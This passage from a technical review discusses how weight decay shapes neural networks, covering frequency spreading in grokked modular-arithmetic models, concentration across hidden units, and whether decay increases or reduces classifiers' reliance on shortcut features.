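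Schiffman also fitted a linear map that turns the average activation for each answer into the average for the next one, and counted the rotations in it. With weight decay, this count approached the maximum of 26. The count is weaker evidence than the ablations because it ignores how strong each rotation is. If the 53 averages span 52 dimensions, a linear map can reproduce the whole cycle exactly, and that map will contain all 26 rotations even if some are weak.

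### The minimum-norm argument

Schiffman's explanation is that many weak frequencies can separate the labels with smaller weights than one strong frequency. Let aₖ be the strength of frequency k. Its contribution to separating the correct label from the label next to it is aₖψₖ, where

ψₖ = 1 − cos(2πk/p)

Once the network has fitted its data, decay pushes it towards the smallest weights that still keep the labels separated by some margin δ. If the sum of squared weights is roughly the sum of the squared strengths, training in effect solves

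minimise Σ aₖ² subject to Σ aₖψₖ ≥ δ

A network with one frequency needs aₖ = δ/ψₖ, which gives a weight decay penalty of δ²/ψₖ². For p = 53, the best single choice is frequency 26, where ψₖ is almost 2 and the penalty is about 0.25δ². If the network uses all the frequencies, the penalty is smallest when each aₖ is proportional to ψₖ, and it is then δ²/Σψₖ². Since Σψₖ² is 3p/4, or 39.75, this is about 0.025δ². Using every frequency reduces the penalty about tenfold, for the same reason that weight decay in a single layer splits weight among copies of a feature.

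This solution isn't perfectly even across frequencies. Those that barely separate neighbouring labels get little strength, and the participation ratio is about 17.7 out of 26.

The constraint covers only one wrong label, the neighbour of the correct one. The argument is stronger if the same margin is required against every wrong label. Any single frequency gives some wrong label a score of 0.993, against 1 for the correct label, so a network with one frequency would need a strength of about 142δ and incur a penalty of about 20,300δ². The best solution gives all 26 frequencies equal strength, which makes the gap 26.5 times that strength for every wrong label and reduces the penalty to 0.037δ².

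Schiffman used the same idea to predict that if every frequency adds to the margin, networks should grok sooner when p is larger, because more frequencies are available. In transformers with p between 31 and 101, the delay between fitting and generalising fell as p increased. Schiffman's fitted formula gives about 4,300 steps at p = 31 and 890 at p = 101. A larger p also means more training examples, but giving the network more examples at p = 31 barely changed the delay.

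Zhang and colleagues report the opposite trend. In their experiments, the time to grok grew roughly as p to the power 2.2, which makes it about 20 times longer at p = 113 than at p = 29. They used mini-batches and measured the total training time, whereas Schiffman used the full training set at each step and measured only the delay after fitting. The prediction therefore doesn't hold across set-ups.

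### Whether the cost is quadratic

The argument for using every frequency depends on the weight decay penalty being quadratic in each frequency's strength. This is true for a single layer of weights but not here, because a frequency's strength in the output is a product of weights from several layers.

Wang and colleagues derived this for a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has weights from a, weights from b and weights to the output. While the weights are small, each frequency develops separately within each unit. If its three amplitudes all have size x and their phases match, x changes at the rate

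Cx² − λx

where C is a constant set by the data. This is the rate found earlier for paths through three layers. A frequency grows only if x starts above λ/C, and otherwise decays towards zero. Doubling λ doubles the size it needs.

The output strength of such a frequency is x³, so the 2/L formula for separate paths gives a penalty of 3a^(2/3) for a strength of a. The table compares this with the quadratic penalty for p = 53, with a required margin of 1 against every wrong label. It assumes that all the frequencies in use are equally strong, need the same number of units and share no weights. The two penalties are in different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

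| Frequencies used | Quadratic cost | Cost for a product of three weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 20,300 | 82 |
| 1, 4, 14 and 23 | 0.77 | 6.9 |
| All 26 | 0.037 | 8.8 |

If the weight penalty is quadratic in each frequency's strength, using all 26 frequencies gives a far smaller penalty than using four. If strength is a product of three weights, four well-chosen frequencies give a smaller penalty than either one or 26, because one frequency leaves too small a margin and 26 need too many moderately large weights. Ding and colleagues found that a similar number of frequencies, three to five, survived training, although their network had more layers and the match may be a coincidence.

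A transformer has at least as many layers of weights between its input and output, so the quadratic assumption is doubtful for Schiffman's networks too. The ablation results don't depend on that assumption. Decay did cause the subspace to grow in those networks, but the minimum-norm argument may not explain why.

Pracher and colleagues' theory offers another possible reason. In their model of a single frequency, the growth driven by leftover error balances decay at

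Λ = −λ + √(λ² + ay)

where y is the size of the target component and a is the strength of the coupling between error and growth. This is above zero for any λ, so every frequency in the target survives. However, the model treats a as constant and ignores competition between frequencies. It also uses squared loss, which asks the network to reproduce exact targets that contain every frequency equally. The cross-entropy loss that Ding and colleagues used only rewards separating the correct label from the others, and a few frequencies can do that.

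### Why the two results differ

Ding's and Schiffman's networks had similar values of p and the same embedding size, so neither explains the difference. Longer training doesn't explain it either. Each step removed 0.5% of every weight in Ding's networks at the default λ and 0.1% in Schiffman's, which took about three steps per epoch. Over the whole of training, these removals add up to 150 times the size of a weight in Ding's networks (30,000 steps) and about 60 times in Schiffman's (60,000 steps), so decay had more opportunity to act in Ding's networks, which kept few frequencies.

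Ding and colleagues looked at the embedding, while Schiffman removed directions from a later layer. A nonlinear layer can create new frequencies from old ones. For example, squaring a cosine produces a cosine of twice the frequency. A network could therefore have few frequencies in its embedding and many in later layers. But this is unlikely to be the full explanation. In Schiffman's transformers for p = 31, 90% of the embedding's power was spread over 9 or 10 of the 15 possible frequencies, a larger share than in Ding's networks.

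Schiffman also used dropout, switching off a random 10% of activations during training, while Ding and colleagues list no dropout. Sager and colleagues found that dropout by itself spreads the computation over more units. Schiffman used dropout in both branches, so dropout alone can't explain the effect of switching off decay. But decay might produce this redundancy only in networks that also have dropout.

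The comparisons also start at different stages of training. Ding and colleagues varied λ from the first step, when all the frequencies were weak and competing, and their network without decay never learned the rule. Schiffman changed λ only after the networks had learned the rule, and both branches had already trained with strong decay.

Decay may have different effects at these two stages. Early on, it would eliminate frequencies that are too weak to grow. Later, the leftover error would make some of them return, and decay would spread the margin over them. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from the initial embedding, the network did revive others and ended with four. Yet their networks stopped at a handful, so something else, such as the architecture or dropout, must also matter. Neither experiment tests this explanation. A direct test would apply both measurements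 to the same networks throughout training, at several values of λ and with and without dropout.

### Concentration in the embedding and in the units

Zhang and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the embedding's frequencies were in their 48-layer transformer, which they trained without dropout for 100,000 steps at λ values of 0, 0.1 and 1. The coefficient rose sharply around the time of grokking even at λ = 0, so decay wasn't the only cause of the concentration. Stronger decay tended to raise it further, which agrees with Ding's trend in a much shallower network. However, the coefficient isn't a count of frequencies. Zhang and colleagues' spectrum also divides each frequency's power among patterns across the 512 embedding coordinates, so concentration in those patterns raises the coefficient too.

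Wang and colleagues instead counted units in a network with 2,000 hidden units, which they trained on addition modulo 113 after replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the labels and got almost every test question wrong. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it still memorised the random labels but answered nearly all the test questions correctly. At λ = 0.0005 it generalised and did not fit the random labels, and at λ = 0.001 it failed to learn.

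With decay, the norms of most units shrank to zero while a few grew, each responding mainly to one frequency. The gradient that made them grow came almost entirely from the correctly labelled examples. Decay therefore concentrated the network on fewer units, but not necessarily on few frequencies, because 56 units would be enough to give each possible frequency its own unit.

### Changing which units decay removes

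Sager and colleagues showed that the concentration depends on how decay compares with each unit's gradient. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on addition modulo 31, using Adam with a coupled L2 penalty of λ = 0.001. The participation ratio of the first layer's outgoing weight norms was about 154 units, and 84 units were nearly unused.

They then rescaled the gradient of each unit's incoming weights to the same size, and the participation ratio rose to 254. Adjusting only each unit's decay had the same effect. When they equalised the gradients but kept each unit's original ratio of gradient to decay, the network stayed concentrated. This fits Mehta and colleagues' explanation of inactive filters, in which some units receive too little gradient to offset decay.

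Changing the overall strength of decay had much less effect. Across a grid of learning rates and values of λ, the participation ratio stayed between about 136 and 161 units.

Equalising the gradients also made the network rely on more frequencies. The table shows test accuracy after Sager and colleagues kept or removed the strongest of the 15 frequencies in the input weights.

| Test | Ordinary training | Equalised gradients |
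|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top 6 | 86% | 69% |
| Keep only the top 10 | 100% | 93% |
| Remove the top 4 | 44% | 73% |
| Remove the top 6 | 19% | 46% |

The equalised networks lost less accuracy when their strongest frequencies were removed, but needed more frequencies to work well. They were also harder to damage by removing units. When Sager and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit lowered accuracy the most, the ordinary network fell below 50% accuracy after 23 removals and the equalised one after 61. Before any removals, the equalised networks were slightly less accurate (97.6% compared with 99.8%).

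The baseline participation ratio depends on the optimiser. In a transformer trained using AdamW, it was already 91% of the number of units when weight decay excluded the normalisation parameters, compared with 61% when decay included them.

In Sager's ordinary networks, the computation was spread almost evenly over the units when the network first fitted its training data, and became concentrated between then and grokking. It stayed concentrated for up to 200,000 epochs of continued weight decay, so continuing decay after grokking doesn't always spread a computation out again. This doesn't contradict Schiffman's result, because Sager's networks had no dropout and used a coupled L2 penalty, and Sager and colleagues tracked units over time, not frequencies.

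## Reliance on shortcuts and behaviour on new data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not on new data, such as the water behind a seabird in a photo. In experiments, stronger weight decay sometimes reduces a classifier's reliance on shortcuts and sometimes increases it. Decay should reduce reliance on any one shortcut if it makes the classifier use more of the available evidence. However, it tends to favour whichever feature can fit the labels with the smallest weights, which may be the shortcut or a stable feature, one that still predicts the label on new data.

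"Features" here means learned concepts, such as the colour of a border or the shape of a digit. Unless stated otherwise, λ is the strength of a coupled L2 penalty.

### The advantage of a large scale

Suppose a stable feature always equals the label, which is +1 or −1. A shortcut feature is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of training examples. To change the output by 1, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the stable feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared weight, is then 100 times larger for the stable feature (1 versus 0.01).

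The table shows results for a linear model that minimises half the average squared error plus the penalty, with unlimited data. The contributions are for an example with the label +1 and a shortcut that matches it. If the shortcut has the opposite sign to the label, its contribution changes sign.

| λ | Contribution of stable feature | Contribution of shortcut | Participation ratio | Output when shortcut is wrong |
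|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 1.42 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.76 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 1.11 | −0.66 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.03 | −0.39 |

Without decay, the model uses only the stable feature. As the decay strength λ rises, reliance first spreads over both features and then concentrates on the shortcut. When λ is about 0.46, the two features contribute equally and the participation ratio reaches its maximum of 2. At that point, the output for an example with a misleading shortcut is zero, and with stronger decay the model gets every such example wrong. Relying on more features therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable.

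This is another case of weight decay shrinking low-variance directions, because the stable feature varies little here. If both features had the same scale, the stable one would contribute more at every λ.

### Shortcuts combined with memorised noise

Real inputs also contain irrelevant details that a classifier can use to memorise individual examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, represented such details by adding 298 coordinates of random noise to the same pair of features in each input. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples.

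In one experiment, a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with logistic loss and no weight decay classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Using the stable feature alone would have given 100% accuracy on both. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. The classifier used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the 100 or so training examples where the shortcut was wrong.

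Removing weight decay doesn't prevent reliance on shortcuts, because gradient descent on logistic loss is itself biased towards solutions that need only small weights. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, its weights keep growing, but their direction approaches that of the shortest weight vector that classifies every example correctly by a fixed margin. A shortcut feature with large values helps keep that vector short because it needs only a small weight.

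Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut contributes more than the stable feature to this solution if the shortcut is wrong on fewer than a tenth of the training examples, there are enough noise coordinates, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. But the constants in the proof require more than 100,000 coordinates for each training example on which the shortcut is wrong, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment, which had 300 coordinates in total.

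Puli and colleagues then tested weight decay with AdamW on inputs with 800 coordinates. A λ of 0.00000001 raised test accuracy to about 50% and lowered the loss on examples with a misleading shortcut, which suggests less memorisation. Weaker decay made little difference, and stronger decay gave lower accuracy than no decay. They explain this with the scale argument that, when the weights have to be small, the shortcut and the noise reduce the loss more than the stable feature does.

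The improvement at the weakest useful setting is puzzling. Under the PyTorch convention, with an illustrative learning rate of 0.01, that λ would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by 0.0005% over 50,000 steps. Either the experiment scaled λ differently or something else raised the accuracy. The harm from stronger decay is easier to explain, even though AdamW limits each weight separately. If no weight can exceed 1/λ, the shortcut can contribute up to 10/λ and the stable feature only 1/λ. (Under AdamW, the number of coordinates that carry a shortcut matters too, and Treny Ortega found that it can reverse the comparison with SGD.)

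Strong weight decay can be used deliberately to train a classifier that relies on a shortcut. The Correct-n-Contrast method first trains such a classifier, then uses its predictions to guess which training examples have a misleading shortcut. According to Puli and colleagues, the method's published results on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, required unusually strong decay in this first stage, such as λ = 1. With this decay, the first classifier relied on the background without overfitting.

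On photographs of celebrities, however, Puli and colleagues found that classifiers relied less on a shortcut when trained with a high learning rate and strong weight decay. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was the person's gender. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of hair colour and gender the classifier handles worst. It varied by more than 20 percentage points between settings, and the highest, 72.8%, came from a run with a high learning rate and strong decay. They think these settings made training unstable and stopped the classifier from becoming very confident. The result can't be attributed to decay alone, because both settings changed together and the best classifier came from an early epoch of its run.

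Penalising the classifier's squared output instead of its squared weights removes the advantage of features with larger values, because an output of 1 has the same penalty whichever feature produces it. Adding this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 81.4% on the celebrity photographs and from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds. These figures are averages over only two seeds.

### How the data determine reliance on a shortcut

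In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) derived a formula for how much ridge regression relies on a shortcut. Each input has a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part that is merely correlated with the core. In a picture of a boat, these might be the boat and the blue water behind it.

One way to measure a model's reliance on the background is to replace the core part of each image with an unrelated one, such as a truck, and keep the background. The measure is the covariance C between the model's new output and the original label. If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

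With many examples and features, the fitted weights behave as if they were

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σθ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, θ holds the true weights and τ is an effective penalty. C is then the sum, over the spurious coordinates, of each coordinate's weight times its covariance with the label. The effective penalty τ is larger than λ when data are limited. With twice as many examples as features, it can be up to 2λ.

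If λ is zero and there are more examples than features, C is zero on average. Least squares then recovers the true weights apart from errors due to label noise, and those errors don't systematically favour the shortcut. As λ rises from zero, C grows, then returns to zero at very large λ. In the earlier two-feature example, C is 0.8 times the shortcut's contribution and peaks at λ = 6.

The fall at large λ occurs because all the outputs shrink, which reduces their covariance with anything. It doesn't mean that the model now relies on better evidence. In the table above, the shortcut's contribution drops from 0.70 to 0.40 between λ = 10 and λ = 100, but its share of the total rises from 95% to 98%. C is therefore a poor guide to concentration when decay is very strong.

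Bombari and Mondelli's upper limits on C allow it to be large only if the spurious part is correlated with the core. At small λ, the limit is higher if the core nearly determines the spurious part, and also if the spurious part varies strongly along a few directions, as a uniform background does. They tested the last point on pictures of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10. When they evened out the background's variance across directions, the background became harder to learn and C fell at λ = 1.

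They also proved that tuning λ on ordinary test data doesn't prevent reliance on the shortcut. With enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising with λ. The shortcut helps on ordinary test data because it is still correlated with the label. Testing whether decay increased reliance on a shortcut therefore requires data in which that correlation doesn't hold.

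In two-layer ReLU networks trained on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10, C was well above zero even with almost no weight decay. To explain this, Bombari and Mondelli analysed a simpler network with a fixed random first layer and many more units than training examples. This network makes nearly the same predictions as linear ridge regression with a penalty that stays above zero even when λ is zero. Weight decay adds to that penalty, but adds less in wider networks. A wide network may therefore keep much of its preference for the shortcut when weight decay is removed.

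### When the shortcut needs larger weights

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that weight decay usually works against shortcuts. A shortcut concentrates the evidence in a few channels, which need large weights, while a stable solution can spread it over many features with small weights. If so, moderate decay should slowly move a network from the shortcut to the stable solution. This is close to the common claim about decay, but it assumes that the shortcut features are not larger in scale than the other features.

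Their own experiment doesn't show the predicted benefit. They added a border to CIFAR-10 images, whose colour matched the class in 95% of training images, and trained a six-layer network with AdamW. On images without borders, accuracy was 58–69% at λ between 0.001 and 0.01, and 55–58% between 0.05 and 0.3. It fell to 26–44% at λ of 0.5 and 1, where decay kept the weights so small that the network probably also fitted the training data less well.

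A clearer benefit appears in experiments on training guided by feature attributions, which are scores for how strongly each part of an input affects the output. Annotations mark the irrelevant pixels in each image, and an extra penalty discourages the network from responding to them. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) tested several versions of this training on DecoyMNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, each with a small grey patch in a randomly chosen corner. The shade of the patch matches the label exactly in training but is unrelated to it in the test images.

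Ordinary training without weight decay gave an average accuracy of 63.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%. Combining weight decay with an established method that penalises the output's gradient at the marked pixels raised these to 92.2% and 85.4%.

Ghitu and colleagues then varied both λ and the share of training images that were annotated. For four of the methods, worst-group accuracy on DecoyMNIST didn't change with the share of annotated images, but fell quickly as λ moved away from its tuned value. They concluded that weight decay was the main source of these methods' resistance to the shortcut, or at least necessary for it. A fifth method, which limits how far the gradient at the marked pixels can vary, worked equally well at every λ but failed without any annotations. On skin images with a coloured patch, weight decay again mattered for most methods, but the share of annotated images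 also mattered slightly.

The scale argument may explain why decay helped on DecoyMNIST, though Ghitu and colleagues don't offer this explanation. If the ten shades are evenly spaced, the patches for neighbouring digits differ by only a ninth of the brightness range. Because the patches are also small, the network would need large weights to tell them apart. It could distinguish the digits' shapes with smaller weights, since these differ over many pixels at full contrast. But decay also lowers sensitivity to useful pixels, which may be why too much of it reduced accuracy.

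### Removing a leftover rule

Decay can also help by removing a rule that the network no longer needs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. They trained 30 networks for each combination of depth (one, two or three layers) and λ (0, 0.001 or 0.01).

Two rules fit the training data perfectly, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The new strings satisfied only the first rule, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

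All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay followed the counting rule on the new strings. Of the 30 without it, 18 classified the new strings by whether the first symbol was an opening bracket. This rule gets only about three quarters of the training strings right, yet these networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers think the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Many one-layer networks that ended with the counting rule also seemed to have used the first-symbol rule earlier in training.

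The researchers scored answers against the nesting rule. The first-symbol networks got about 55% of the new strings right, because about 55% of those strings began with a closing bracket. The networks with decay scored 0%. Decay thus made the one-layer networks more consistent, but the rule they learned was correct only if counting was the intended task. Decay increased the preference for nesting in two-layer networks and for counting in three-layer networks.

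The decay was also very weak. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and over at most a million steps, decoupled decay with λ = 0.001 would shrink an unused weight by less than 10%. A coupled penalty under Adam could remove unused weights much faster. If the networks used decoupled decay, a small change in the weights must have been enough to change the rule.

Strong weight decay doesn't guarantee that a network keeps a better rule after learning it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports experiments in which networks classified the sum of a sequence as odd or even, with a shortcut available. In one configuration at λ = 0.4, 21 of 30 runs reached the threshold for learning the real rule, but 15 of those did so only briefly before returning to roughly the accuracy that the shortcut alone would give.

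### What decides the direction

The shortcut's scale matters most when both features predict every training label. In a linear model with any λ above zero, a shortcut of scale B then supplies

B² / (B² + 1)

of the output, if the stable feature has a scale of 1. For B = 10 this is 99%, for B = 1 it is half, and for B = 0.1 it is 1%. The even split at B = 1 is the usual sharing between copies of a feature. Increasing λ shrinks both contributions equally and leaves the split unchanged.

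The coloured borders and the grey patches fit this pattern. When the border matched the class in every training image, Truong and Truong's network, even with λ = 0.1, scored 10.2% on images without borders, which is about chance for ten classes. The patch on DecoyMNIST was just as reliable in training, but some networks with well-chosen decay largely ignored it. The architectures and tests also differed, so scale may not be the only reason for the different results.

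If the shortcut is sometimes wrong in training, the network has to fit the exceptions in some other way. Truong and Truong kept λ at 0.1 and varied how often the border matched the class. Accuracy on images without borders was 78.2% when the border matched in half of the training images, 74.8% when it matched in 80%, and 58.5% when it matched in 95%.

The effect of weight decay depends on how the network would otherwise fit the training examples where the shortcut fails. If it would memorise noise in those examples, mild decay can help by making memorisation harder, as Puli and colleagues' results suggest. If it would use a stable feature that needs large weights, stronger decay reduces its reliance on that feature, and it starts to get those examples wrong.

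The amount of training data also affects whether a network relies on a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of itself and the training labels. For example, a shortcut might take 100 bits to describe and leave 0.5 bits of error per label, while a stable rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves none. The shortcut then gives the shorter total below 1,800 examples, and the stable rule above. With still more data, a network may switch again, to complex cues that are slightly more predictive in training but fail elsewhere. Stronger decay should act somewhat like less data, since both give simplicity more importance relative to fit. But Marty and colleagues didn't vary decay, and a rule with small weights doesn't always have a short description.

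### Many units, one kind of evidence

A shortcut can be spread over many units and still be only one kind of evidence, like the ten copies of a brightness signal. For example, changing the colour of a border changes, at the same time, every unit that responds to that colour.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that shortcut learning in image classifiers is distributed throughout the network, not concentrated in particular layers. Earlier layers mostly contributed by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing information about the features that define the class. Removing a few units from such a network might do little damage, but the network could still fail whenever the shortcut is misleading.

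Robustness to ablation, such as the redundancy Doimo and colleagues found in networks with decay, is weak evidence of robustness to new data, because the redundant units may all carry the same evidence. To count the kinds of evidence a network uses, an experimenter has to change the concepts in the input one at a time, for example by swapping the background while keeping the object, and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this at several values of the decay coefficient λ, with networks that fit the training data equally well, would show whether decay broadens the evidence a classifier uses or only increases the number of units that carry it.
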